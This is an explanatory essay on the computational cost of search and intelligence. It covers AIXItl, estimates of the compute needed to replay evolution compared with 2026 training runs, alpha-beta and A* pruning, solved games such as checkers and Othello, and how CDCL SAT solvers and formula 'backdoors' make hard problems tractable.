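Hutter also defined AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per decision. Each program must output an action and a rating, which is its estimate of future reward.

AIXItl first searches every possible proof up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs proven never to overrate themselves. Without this test, a useless program could get its actions chosen by giving itself an enormous rating. On every turn, AIXItl runs all the programs it has kept and takes the action recommended by the one with the highest rating. According to Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, searching proofs of up to L bits takes about L^2 × 2^L steps, and each decision then takes about 2^l × t steps, where l is the maximum program length in bits and t is the maximum number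 of steps each program may run per turn.

Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any program within the limits l and t that has a short enough proof of this kind. But the theorem measures intelligence by the ratings. A program that plays excellent chess but can prove little about its future results can safely give itself only a low rating, and the theorem then guarantees little more than that rating for AIXItl. AIXItl also takes up to 2^l times as long as the programs it outperforms. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter wrote that the best conceivable result would be an agent that takes only t steps and is at least as intelligent as every other program that takes t steps, though such an agent may not exist.

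With l set to 100 and t to a billion, the machine in the growth table would take 40 trillion years to make one decision. Even at Lloyd's limit for the whole universe, l could not go much above 400 bits, or 50 characters.

### Whether AIXI is brute force

Critics of AIXI call it brute-force search written as mathematics. Its defenders reply that the formula defines the best action but not how to find it, and that AIXItl learns from experience.

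AIXI is a definition rather than an algorithm, so its defenders are right that it is not brute force. AIXItl does fit the strict meaning of brute force, since it goes through every proof up to a given length and then runs every program that has passed its test. However, it searches for programs rather than solutions, and those programs need not use brute force themselves. If a clever chess program passes the test, AIXItl can play chess the same way, using 2^l times as much computation.

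Some critics also argue that AIXItl looks good only because the theory assumes that the agent knows nothing about its problems, and that an agent designed for the actual world could do far better by using what people know about it. Under the no-free-lunch theorems, a related result, all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. But Solomonoff's weights favour environments that a short program can describe, which is an assumption about the world, though a very general one.

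The choice of programming language can also build in knowledge. In a language with a built-in command for recognising faces, a program that has to recognise them might be thousands of bits shorter, and the factor 2^l would shrink accordingly. But whoever designs the language has to know how to recognise faces. Lighthill had made much the same complaint about heuristics.

### What an approximation of AIXI could play

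*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) described the first version of AIXI that ordinary computers could run. This version replaced both of AIXI's exhaustive searches.

AIXI adds up the weights of all possible programs. Veness and colleagues used only simple models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. Each model is a tree of questions about those bits, and smaller trees get more weight. There are more than 2^(2^19) such trees with up to 20 levels of questions, but they share so many branches that a method called context tree weighting can average all their predictions exactly in about 20 steps per bit. However, the agent can't learn a pattern that depends on events further back, or on arithmetic, such as the sequence of prime numbers.

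AIXI also considers every possible future. The agent instead uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out a random sample of futures and spends more time on actions that have done well so far.

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describes the test games, which included Kuhn poker, played with a deck of three cards, and a version of Pacman in which the player can't see the whole maze. In poker, the opponent played a theoretically perfect strategy. In Pacman, the agent received 8 bits of reward and 16 bits of observation on each turn, four of which showed the walls around it. The ghosts wandered at random until they came within five squares of the agent, then chased it for a while. With four possible moves and 2^24 possible responses, a single turn has about 67 million outcomes, and ten turns have about 10^78.

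The agent started without the rules of any game, but it came close to the best possible score in most of the small ones, including Kuhn poker. In Pacman it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to hunt the ghosts after eating a power pill. These results are impressive, but the games were much simpler than chess. Making the agent practical meant giving up the generality that the theorems about AIXI depend on.

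### The cost of repeating evolution

Evolution has produced general intelligence at least once, so another approach is to rerun evolution on a computer. Moravec used evolution in 1976 to argue that human-level AI was feasible, and the philosopher David Chalmers later gave a version of the argument. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) asked how much computing power rerunning evolution would need.

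Evolution keeps what works and makes small changes to it, as Friedberg's learning machine was designed to do, rather than searching exhaustively. Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. That is enough to test every DNA sequence of about 50 to 66 letters, while the human genome has about three billion.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to replay evolution by counting neurons, because they assumed that most of the computation would go into simulating brains to see how well each creature does. The world has about 10^19 insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, they have 10^24 in total, and adding the other animals might bring this to 10^25. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time, and a realistic electrical model takes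 1.2 million. More detailed models could take several thousand times more than that, and cruder ones up to a thousand times less than the simple model. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that replaying a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second. The upper figure follows from their numbers, but the lower one should be about 10^34.

The computer would have to sustain these speeds for the whole year, performing between about 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations in total. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 performed 10^16 operations a second. Computers had recently been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster, and at that pace they would need about a century to reach the lowest of these speeds.

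A designer could probably search for intelligence more efficiently than evolution did. Evolution did not select only for intelligence, and much of the selection was for other things, such as success in the contest between immune systems and parasites. It also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding this waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but had no good way to tell which. They did not include the computation needed to simulate bodies or an environment. They thought a simple artificial environment would probably be enough, though a physically exact one would take far too much computation to be feasible.

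*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a similar calculation but assumed that brains perform less computation. Animals have had neurons for roughly 600 million years, or about 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 operations a second, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10^25 operations a second, or 10^41 over the whole period. With Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons and their simple neuron model, the total would be a few thousand times higher.

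Cotra had not investigated the inputs closely and thought researchers could improve on evolution in fairly obvious ways, such as using smaller populations. She kept the figure at 10^41 partly to allow for computation she had left out, such as simulating the DNA of the earliest animals. She gave it only a 10% weight in her forecast of when AI would transform the economy, and put about 10% on the possibility that 2020 methods would need even more computation. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, agreed that using as much computation as evolution did would probably produce something as intelligent as people, but he did not accept her calculation of that amount.

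### Whether evolution was lucky

Both estimates cover a single planet, which is enough only if evolution did not need extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with the possibility that only one in 10^1000 does. People would find that evolution had produced them in either case, because nobody exists to observe the planets where it failed. Human existence alone therefore does not show that intelligence is easy to evolve. If it is hard, a computer might have to simulate an enormous number of planets.

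The strength of this objection depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which is unsettled. According to the Self-Indication Assumption, a person should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, about 10^1000 times as many planets would have people like us as if it evolves only with difficulty. Someone who at first thought the two possibilities equally likely should therefore conclude that easy evolution is 10^1000 times as likely. Some people object that this settles the matter while considering almost no evidence. According to the rival Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers. Under this assumption, the fact that humans evolved does not favour either possibility, so one has to settle the question using other facts about evolution.

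The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately. Crows and elephants, which split from the human line long ago, are also clever. The steps from a simple nervous system to a clever animal were therefore probably not very unlikely. Nervous systems themselves might still have been luck, since all these animals inherited them from the same ancestor, and so might the last step to human intelligence.

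The timing of evolution on Earth also makes it unlikely that intelligence required a long series of lucky accidents. Suppose that it required several hard steps, each of which would normally take much longer than a planet like Earth stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, they fall at random points in the habitable period. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.5 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, so every step on Earth fell within the first 80% of the period. The chance of this is 0.8^7, or 21%, with seven hard steps, and about 1% with 20. The same model makes it unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated.

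This evidence weakens the objection but does not remove it. Even one or two hard steps could make planets with intelligent life extremely rare, and the timing would look the same however unlikely each step was.

### Comparison with the training runs of 2026

Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) reports Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with nearly 10^27 operations. GPT-1 took about 1.8 × 10^19 in 2018, less than a fifty-millionth as many. Cotra's figure for evolution is still about 100 trillion times GPT-6 Astra's total, and the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range is about 300 billion times that total.

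Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it would reach 10^41 operations in about 20 years, but the power supply makes this hard to believe. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) reports that the energy needed to train the largest models is doubling every year, even though chips are becoming more efficient. Researchers expect this energy use to be comparable to New York's present consumption by 2030. Another 16 years of doubling would bring it to about 65,000 times that.

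Cotra also calculated the computation in a single human life. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 operations, a thousandth of what GPT-6 Astra took. She expected AI to need more than this, because babies are born with abilities that evolved and the AI systems of the time needed far more experience than a child. Her median estimates for training a neural network that could transform the economy ranged from 10^31 to 10^38 operations, between her estimates for a lifetime and for evolution.

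Ajeya Cotra's central forecast, which put transformative AI in the 2050s, now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* rejects it as no longer plausible and describes a debate that mostly ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. If that is right, general intelligence will take far less computation than evolution used. The estimate of 10^41 operations for evolution would then be useful only as a loose upper bound, and that bound would still hold only if evolution was not too lucky.

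AIXItl gives a far looser bound than evolution does on the computation needed for general intelligence. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, or six billion bits. If AIXItl had to allow programs that long, a single decision would take a number of steps with about 1.8 billion digits. Even if only 1% of the genome mattered for intelligence, the number would have 18 million digits. Evolution found the genome with perhaps 10^41 operations because each generation started from what had worked before.

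## Pruning the search: alpha-beta, A* and solved games

Evolution and the approximate version of AIXI avoid exhaustive search, but neither guarantees the best answer. A program can skip candidates and still guarantee the best answer if it can prove that each one it skips is no better than one it already has. Alpha-beta pruning does this for games, and A* does it for routes and puzzles. Combined with large stored tables, such methods have established the result of perfect play in checkers and Othello.

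### Alpha-beta pruning on a small tree

A game program looks ahead by building a tree of moves and replies to some depth and scoring the positions at the bottom, with higher scores better for the program. It assumes that it will choose the move with the highest score and its opponent the reply with the lowest. In this example, the program has three moves, and the opponent has three replies to each.

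| Program's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Score after reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

Exhaustive search scores all nine positions and chooses A. Alpha-beta starts with the three replies to A, which give A a value of 5. The first reply to B gets a score of 2. The opponent can choose that reply, so B's value is at most 2 whatever the other replies score, and the program drops B without checking them. The first reply to C gets 4, which is also below 5, so the program drops C too and chooses A after scoring five positions.

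In deeper trees, the program tracks two numbers. Alpha is the score it can already guarantee, and beta is the score the opponent can already hold it to. The program stops searching a position once it can prove that the position's value lies outside the range between them.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it had tried C, then B, then A, and checked the replies to each from the highest score to the lowest, it would have had to score all nine positions.

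Newell, Shaw and Simon described a form of alpha-beta pruning in 1958. John McCarthy later remarked, in a passage quoted on the chess programmers' reference page *Alpha Beta*, that humans characteristically prune this way when they play, but that early chess programmers such as Turing and Shannon did not notice it. For example, a player who sees that a move loses the queen does not look for other things wrong with it.

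### The saving from good move order

In 1975 Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore published an analysis of how much searching alpha-beta can save. If every position offers b moves and the program looks d plies ahead, where a ply is one move by one player, exhaustive search scores b^d positions. If the program always tries the best move first, alpha-beta scores only 2 × b^(d/2) − 1 positions when d is even.

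To see why, suppose the program has to prove that a position is worth exactly 5. To show that it can get at least 5, it needs one good move at each of its own turns but has to consider every reply by the opponent. It follows one branch at half of the plies and b branches at the other half, so it reaches b^(d/2) positions. Showing that the opponent can hold it to 5 takes another b^(d/2) positions. The line on which both sides play their best moves belongs to both sets, so the formula subtracts 1. In the small example, b is 3 and d is 2, which gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

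A chess position offers about 35 moves. For a search of eight plies, the numbers are:

| Method | Formula | Positions scored | Time at one position per microsecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 35^8 | about 2.25 × 10^12 | 26 days |
| Alpha-beta with perfect order | 2 × 35^4 − 1 | 3,001,249 | 3 seconds |

A real program does not know the best move in advance. If it tried moves in random order, it would score something like a billion positions. Most programs therefore search one ply deep, then two, then three, starting each round with the move that came out best in the previous one. Repeating the search adds little work because each round is several times larger than the one before.

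Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, measured how well move ordering works in three tournament programs, for chess, checkers and Othello. They looked at positions where one good move was enough to skip the rest, and counted how often the first move tried was good enough. Where the programs had searched deeply, it was more than 90% of the time. Near the bottom of the tree, where the programs had no earlier round of search to guide them, the figure was still about 90% in chess and checkers but only 75% in Othello. Netlib's *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* also describes the ordering in real chess programs as almost perfect.

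Plaat and colleagues found that the smallest tree that proves a search's result is much smaller than the one researchers had used as the measure of a perfect search. A program stops at the first move that refutes a position, but another refutation might take far less work to check. In chess, for example, a series of checks leaves the opponent few legal replies. Nobody can calculate the exact size of the smallest tree for a search of significant depth, because the number of trees to compare grows exponentially.

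### A* and estimates that never exceed the true cost

Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published A* in 1968. It finds the path from a start to a goal that minimizes a total, such as the distance driven between two towns. The program gives each place it has reached a score, f = g + h, where g is the total so far and h is an estimate of what remains. It repeatedly "opens" the place with the lowest score by looking at every road leading on from there, and it stops when the goal has the lowest score.

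Suppose three roads leave the start, and the program uses straight-line distance as its estimate.

| Town | Distance so far (g) | Straight line to the goal (h) | Score (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 km | 6 km | 8 km |
| B | 4 km | 5 km | 9 km |
| C | 3 km | 9 km | 12 km |

The program opens A and finds a 9 km road to the goal, for a route of 11 km. B still has a lower score, so the program opens B and finds a 5 km road to the goal, for a route of 9 km. The goal now has the lowest score, so the search ends. The program never opens C, however many roads lead on from it, because no route through C can be shorter than 12 km.

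The guarantee holds only if h never exceeds the true remaining distance. Such an estimate is called admissible. If the estimate for B had been 8 km, B's score would have been 12 km, and the program would have accepted the 11 km route and missed the shorter one. An admissible estimate prevents this because any unfinished route passes through some place still waiting to be opened, and that place's score is no higher than the length of the route. So when a complete route has the lowest score, no other route can be shorter.

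The quality of the estimate determines how many places A* opens, because it has to open every place it can reach with a score below the length of the best route. An estimate of zero is always admissible, but it makes A* open everything closer to the start than the goal is. With a perfect estimate, A* would open only places on a best route. In a puzzle where each position leads to b new ones and the solution takes d moves, an estimate that averages e moves reduces the search from about b^d positions to very roughly b^(d−e).

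### Shortest solutions to Rubik's Cube

Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements. *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases* (Korf, 1997) reported the first optimal solutions to randomly scrambled cubes, with a median length of 18 moves. The program used IDA*, a variant of A* that searches repeatedly from the start with a gradually rising limit on f. IDA* doesn't store every position it has reached, so the search itself needs very little memory.

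Korf computed the tables behind these estimates beforehand. One table gives the number of moves needed to solve the corners alone from each of the 88 million arrangements of the eight corner pieces. Solving the whole cube also solves the corners, so this number is never higher than the number of moves the whole cube needs. Two more tables do the same for six edge pieces each. The program uses the largest of the three numbers. Adding them could give too high an estimate, according to TU Berlin notes on the method, because one twist moves corners and edges together and could be counted more than once.

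Korf proposed as a rule of thumb for such searches that the number of positions examined times the number of table entries roughly equals the number of arrangements of the puzzle. The three tables had about 173 million entries, so the rule predicts 250 billion positions per cube. The ten cubes Korf solved took about 350 billion on average. Searching every sequence of 18 moves would have covered about 2 × 10^20 positions.

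The rule implies that a search twice as fast needs twice as much memory for its tables. Grumser (2022) built nearly a terabyte of tables for the cube and found that the relationship still held at sizes a thousand times greater than Korf's. In *Compressing Pattern Databases*, Felner, Meshulam and colleagues used memory more efficiently by merging neighbouring entries, which tend to be similar, so little information is lost. On sliding-tile puzzles and a version of the Towers of Hanoi, this made searches up to a thousand times faster with the same amount of memory.

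Such gains soon become insufficient as puzzles grow. The 4×4×4 Rubik's Cube has about 7 × 10^45 arrangements. If Korf's rule carried over, a terabyte of tables, at two entries per byte, would still leave about 4 × 10^33 positions to search.

### Symmetry, stored positions and endgame tables

Game programs also save work by recognising positions equivalent to ones they have already searched. Noughts and crosses has nine opening moves, but only three are really different (a corner, the middle of a side and the centre), because rotating or reflecting the board turns the others into these. All four opening moves in Othello are equivalent in the same way. A square board has only eight such symmetries, so using them can shrink the search by a factor of eight at most.

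Different sequences of moves can also lead to the same position. In chess, playing moves A, B and C often leads to the same position as playing C, B and A. Programs therefore store the positions they have searched in a table and check it before searching another. Plaat and colleagues found that this made the smallest search tree about four times smaller in chess at a depth of nine plies, and about nine times smaller in checkers at 15 plies. The saving is smaller in Othello, where one move can flip discs all over the board, so changing the order of moves usually changes the resulting position.

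Reusing stored results can cause errors when the rules depend on earlier positions. In checkers, a repeated position can lead to a draw, so the same arrangement of pieces may have different values depending on how the players reached it. The team that solved checkers had to develop a better algorithm to handle this.

Endgame tables are built backwards from the end of the game. In checkers, the program first records the result of every position with one piece, then every position with two, and so on. A capture in a three-piece position leads to a two-piece position whose result is already in the table. When a search reaches a position in the table, it can stop, because it has an exact result instead of an estimate. Tables exist for all chess positions with up to seven pieces and take up more than 16 terabytes even when compressed.

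### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 30 nodes and 480 special-purpose chess chips. *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, or about a billion for all 480, but that Deep Blue averaged about 200 million. The average was lower partly because alpha-beta is hard to divide among processors. The score found on one branch allows the program to skip parts of the next, so chips that search several branches at once do work that a single chip would have avoided.

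Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, or about 36 billion in the three minutes it had for a typical move. That is too few to search even seven plies exhaustively, yet Deep Blue searched about 12 plies and followed forcing lines much further. An exhaustive 12-ply search would cover about 3.4 × 10^18 positions and would have taken the same machine more than 500 years per move. Deep Blue's victory, often called a triumph of brute force, was one only in the loose sense that it relied on heavy computation.

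Deep Blue also depended on human knowledge. Its designers gave chip speed a lower priority than fitting everything onto one chip, including every rule for judging positions they could find in chess books. They also added rules to cover known weaknesses of computer players. The chips could recognise about 8,000 features of a position. Alpha-beta guarantees only that the program chooses as well as an exhaustive search of the same depth with the same scores, so it did not correct mistakes in these hand-built rules. Later programs learned to judge positions from examples or from their own games.

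Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Kasparov's speed at two positions a second, a hundred million times slower than Deep Blue. Kasparov still won one game and drew three. He must have used judgement to ignore far more of the tree than alpha-beta can, since alpha-beta skips only branches that provably cannot change the result of the search.

### Solving checkers and Othello

Solving a game means proving its result when neither side makes a mistake. An ultra-weak solution gives only the result. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves the result from the opening position, and a strong solution does this for every position that can arise.

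*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) presents a weak solution of checkers, showing that the game is a draw with perfect play. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. The project began in 1989 and combined endgame tables with a forward search from the opening. The tables covered all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, compressed into 237 gigabytes. Players must capture when they can, so the number of pieces falls quickly and lines of play soon reach the tables.

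For the forward search, a managing program picked the positions that seemed most useful to the proof and sent them to other computers, about 50 at a time in the last year. At first it treated any position with a clearly good or bad score as won or lost, which produced a provisional proof. It then raised the standard step by step until only proven results counted. This kept the computers from spending years on lines that didn't matter. Good ordering also meant the team had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 possible three-move openings.

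The forward search examined about 10^14 positions, or one for every five million in the game. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that alpha-beta without tables would have needed to examine about 10^21, even with perfect ordering and other generous assumptions. The reduction from 10^21 to 10^14 therefore came mostly from the tables and from recognising repeated positions. Faster hardware also helped a great deal. The eight-piece tables took seven years to compute, from 1989 to 1996, but only a month when the team repeated the work in 2001.

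Othello has about 10^28 positions. Takizawa (2023) proved in *Othello is Solved* that it too is a draw with perfect play. Takizawa began with the 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves, counting symmetrical ones once, and used an existing program, Edax, to estimate the result of each. An alpha-beta search on these estimates picked out 2,587 positions that would be enough to prove a draw if their estimates were right, and all of those estimates were. The proof broke these positions down into 1.5 billion later ones with 36 empty squares, which a modified version of Edax solved by searching about 1.5 × 10^18 positions. At the speed Takizawa reports, a single three-gigahertz processor core would need about 1,300 years for this search.

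Much of the computation went into positions where one side was clearly ahead. A strong player would ignore them, but a proof has to show that every bad move is bad. Edax also took a surprisingly long time on some of these positions. Takizawa suspects that its scoring is unreliable for positions that rarely occur in actual games, which would make it try the wrong moves first. The finished program never loses from the opening position, but it does not always exploit an opponent's mistake, because a weak solution does not require that.

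### Where pruning stops

Perfect alpha-beta reduces the search from b^d positions to about b^(d/2), as if each turn offered √b moves instead of b, or about 6 instead of 35 in chess. The work still grows exponentially with depth. A computer a thousand times faster can look about two plies further ahead with exhaustive search and about four with perfect alpha-beta. Knuth and Moore's count is also a lower limit for any method that searches a regular tree to a fixed depth and learns about it only by scoring the positions at the bottom. Doing better requires knowledge of the particular game, such as the arithmetic that solves nim, and the EXPTIME proof rules out any method that fast for chess on boards of increasing size.

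A* has a similar limit. In 2008 Malte Helmert and Gabriele Röger showed that, on several standard planning problems, A* must open exponentially many states even if its estimate of the remaining distance is never wrong by more than a small fixed number of steps. Some of these problems have polynomial-time algorithms, so in those cases the difficulty comes from the search method rather than the problem.

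Chess is still unsolved, and nobody knows whether White can force a win, according to Yeni Akit's 2026 article on AI and mathematics, *Yapay zekâ matematiğin en zor problemlerine kafa tutuyor ama satrancı hâlâ çözemiyor*. In September 2026 Elon Musk predicted that chess would one day be "fully solved like checkers". Chess.com replied that there are more possible games than atoms in the observable universe and that "to solve chess, you'd have to map all of them", according to Complex's *Chess Website Humiliates Elon Musk on X*. The claim that every game must be mapped is wrong, since the checkers and Othello proofs examined only a tiny fraction of the possible positions. The number of legal chess positions, about 4.6 × 10^44, is a better guide to the difficulty than Shannon's 10^120 games.

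The checkers and Othello solutions allow a rough estimate of the computation needed to solve chess. For a game with N positions, the checkers search examined about N^0.68 and the Othello search about N^0.65. If chess followed the same pattern, a proof would need between 10^29 and 10^30 positions. A machine that examined 10^16 positions a second, roughly what the fastest supercomputers might manage at a hundred steps per position, would take at least 300,000 years. This estimate rests on only two games, and chess may well be harder than it suggests. Every move in Othello fills a square and checkers players have to capture when they can, whereas a chess game can continue for a long time with most of the pieces still on the board. Takizawa thinks chess could be the next major game to be solved, but that solving it may require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

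Go is much further out of reach. The full board has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions. A player typically has around 250 moves to choose from, so even alpha-beta with perfect move ordering would have to follow about 16 at each ply on average. McCarthy considered the ideas that work for chess inadequate for Go. In 2002 a program by Erik van der Werf and colleagues solved the game on a board of 25 points, compared with 361 on the full board.

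## How satisfiability solvers handle hard problems in practice

Pruning still leaves far too many positions to solve chess or Go, but some very large SAT problems can be solved in practice, even though SAT is NP-complete. Moshe Vardi wrote in a 2014 Communications of the ACM editorial that programs called SAT solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables, and that chip and software designers use them daily. A formula with one million variables has about 10^301,030 candidate assignments.

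Practical solvers don't use the 3-SAT algorithm that disproved the exponential time hypothesis, because it helps only on formulas of astronomical size. They still use backtracking, a method from the early 1960s, but they now derive a constraint from each failed attempt that rules out others that would fail for the same reason.

### Backtracking

The conditions in a SAT formula are called clauses, and each is a list of alternatives joined by "or", at least one of which must be true. A backtracking solver assigns values to the variables one at a time, and when a clause fails it returns to the last choice and tries the other value. Martin Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland published this method in 1962. It developed from an earlier procedure by Davis and Putnam that had outperformed Gilmore's theorem prover.

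The method skips every candidate that extends a partial assignment that already violates a clause. It also uses unit propagation. When all but one of a clause's alternatives are false, the last one must be true, so the program sets it without trying the opposite. Setting that value often forces others.

A simple version of backtracking is guaranteed to save time on 3-SAT, and the saving is easy to calculate. Take any clause "x or y or z". In a solution, either x is true, or x is false and y is true, or both are false and z is true. These cases settle one, two and three variables, so the time T(n) for n variables is at most about T(n−1) + T(n−2) + T(n−3), which grows like 1.84^n. MIT's lecture notes *Fine-Grained Algorithms and Complexity* (2018) credit this algorithm to Monien and Speckenmeyer. On the growth table's machine, it raises the limit from 84 variables to 96. The best practically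 meaningful guarantees for 3-SAT reach a few hundred variables. Solvers that handle a million variables must therefore do far better on industrial formulas than on the worst ones.

### Learning from a conflict

Plain backtracking tends to run into the same conflicts repeatedly. João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah addressed this in 1996 with a method now called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), and Roberto Bayardo and Robert Schrag published a similar one in 1997. The formula below has seven variables, so there are 128 possible assignments of true and false.

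| | Clause | The same clause as a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not a or not c or d | If a and c are true, d is true |
| 2 | not c or e | If c is true, e is true |
| 3 | not a or not d or not e | a, d and e are not all true |
| 4 | not a or c or f | If a is true and c is false, f is true |
| 5 | c or not f or g | If c is false and f is true, g is true |
| 6 | not a or not f or not g | a, f and g are not all true |
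| 7 | a or b | At least one of a and b is true |

Suppose the solver first sets a to true. This forces no other variable, so it sets b and then c to true. Clause 1 now forces d to be true, clause 2 forces e to be true, and clause 3 fails.

The solver works backwards from clause 3, which failed because a, d and e were all true. But e was true only because of c, and d only because of a and c, so a and c can never both be true. The solver adds this to the formula as a new clause, "not a or not c". Each step merges two clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation. Clause 2 contains e and clause 3 contains "not e", so at least one of their other alternatives must hold, which gives "not a or not c or not d". Merging this with clause 1 removes d. This way of merging clauses is the resolution rule that Robinson introduced for theorem provers.

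The new clause excludes 32 of the 128 candidates. Half of those 32 have b false, and the solver has not yet visited them. Since b had nothing to do with the conflict, the solver undoes its choices of both c and b and returns to the point where only a had a value. There the new clause forces c to be false, clause 4 forces f to be true, clause 5 forces g to be true, and clause 6 fails. This conflict follows from a being true alone, so the solver learns "not a", which excludes half of all candidates. The solver returns to the start and sets a to false, and clause 7 forces b to be true. It then chooses c to be true, clause 2 forces e to be true, and every clause holds.

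Plain backtracking would have reached both conflicts with b true and again with b false. If it had assigned 30 irrelevant variables between a and c, it could have repeated the conflicts 2^30 times, about a billion.

Solvers also restart periodically. They cancel all their choices, keep the clauses they have learned, and begin again with the variables involved in recent conflicts. A restart frees the solver from a poor early choice with little loss of progress. Learned clauses pile up quickly, so solvers regularly delete the ones that seem least useful.

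Propagation takes up most of the running time, and in 2001 a solver called Chaff made it much faster by watching only two alternatives in each clause. As long as neither is false, the clause cannot force the value of any variable, so Chaff can ignore changes to the others.

If a formula has no solution, the solver eventually reaches a conflict that does not depend on any of its choices. The list of learned clauses is then a proof that no solution exists, which a separate program can check.

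### Results from recent competitions

Solver developers compete almost every year. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) describes a main contest in which 26 solvers, running without parallel computing, had up to 5,000 seconds for each of 400 formulas. The winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327. It found solutions for 173 formulas and proved that 154 others have none. Another solver, CaDiCaL, proved that 161 formulas have no solution. Solvers must supply these proofs, and a formula counts as unsolved if the program that checks the proof runs out of time.

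The 2026 results come from SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the Karlsruhe research group whose solver Mallob won the parallel contest.

| Contest in 2026 | Processor cores | Time limit per formula | Formulas solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 seconds | 301 |

The counts for the two years are not comparable, because the organisers used different formulas and machines. In 2026, the cloud contest allowed five times as much computation per formula as the parallel contest, but in a fifth of the time. The same program solved one more formula in the cloud contest. Over the longer run too, better methods have improved SAT solving more than faster machines have.

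### Circuits and random formulas

Many industrial formulas are easier to solve than their number of variables suggests. A formula that checks a chip has a variable for the output of every gate, but once the inputs have values, unit propagation determines the output of every gate. A circuit with 100 inputs and a million gates therefore has 2^100 cases to consider instead of 2^1,000,000. That is still far too many to try one by one, so the small number of inputs explains only part of the solvers' success.

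Researchers first looked for an explanation in random formulas, where they could control the difficulty. To make a random 3-SAT formula, a program picks three variables for each clause and puts "not" in front of each with probability one half. Each clause excludes one candidate in eight, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2^n × (7/8)^m solutions on average. This average falls below 1 when there are more than about 5.19 clauses per variable, but large random formulas stop having solutions at about 4.27. Between these two ratios, most large formulas have no solutions, but a few have so many that the average stays above 1.

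In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque measured how long backtracking takes on random formulas with three variables per clause. It was fast when there were few clauses per variable, slowest near 4.27 clauses per variable, where about half the formulas have solutions, and faster again beyond that. With few clauses, almost any series of choices leads to a solution, while with many, each choice forces so many values that contradictions appear early. Near 4.27, a solver has to make a long series of choices before it discovers that they were wrong.

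Formulas past the peak in difficulty are easy only compared with those at the peak. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that if the number of clauses per variable stays fixed, at ten for example, resolution proofs that random formulas have no solution almost always grow exponentially with the number of variables.

Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) review the evidence in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* and find that the difficulty of industrial formulas is largely unrelated to the number of clauses per variable. A random formula with a few hundred variables can take a CDCL solver longer than a chip formula with a million. The difference must come from how the variables are connected.

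### Backdoors and communities

In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman proposed an explanation based on backdoors. A backdoor is a set of variables that, once given the right values, leaves a formula simple enough for a fast procedure such as unit propagation to solve. In the seven-variable example, a and c form a backdoor, because setting a to false and c to true leads straight to a solution. The researchers found very small backdoors in some practical formulas. One formula, about planning deliveries, had 6,783 variables and a backdoor of 12 variables, which have only 4,096 possible combinations of values.

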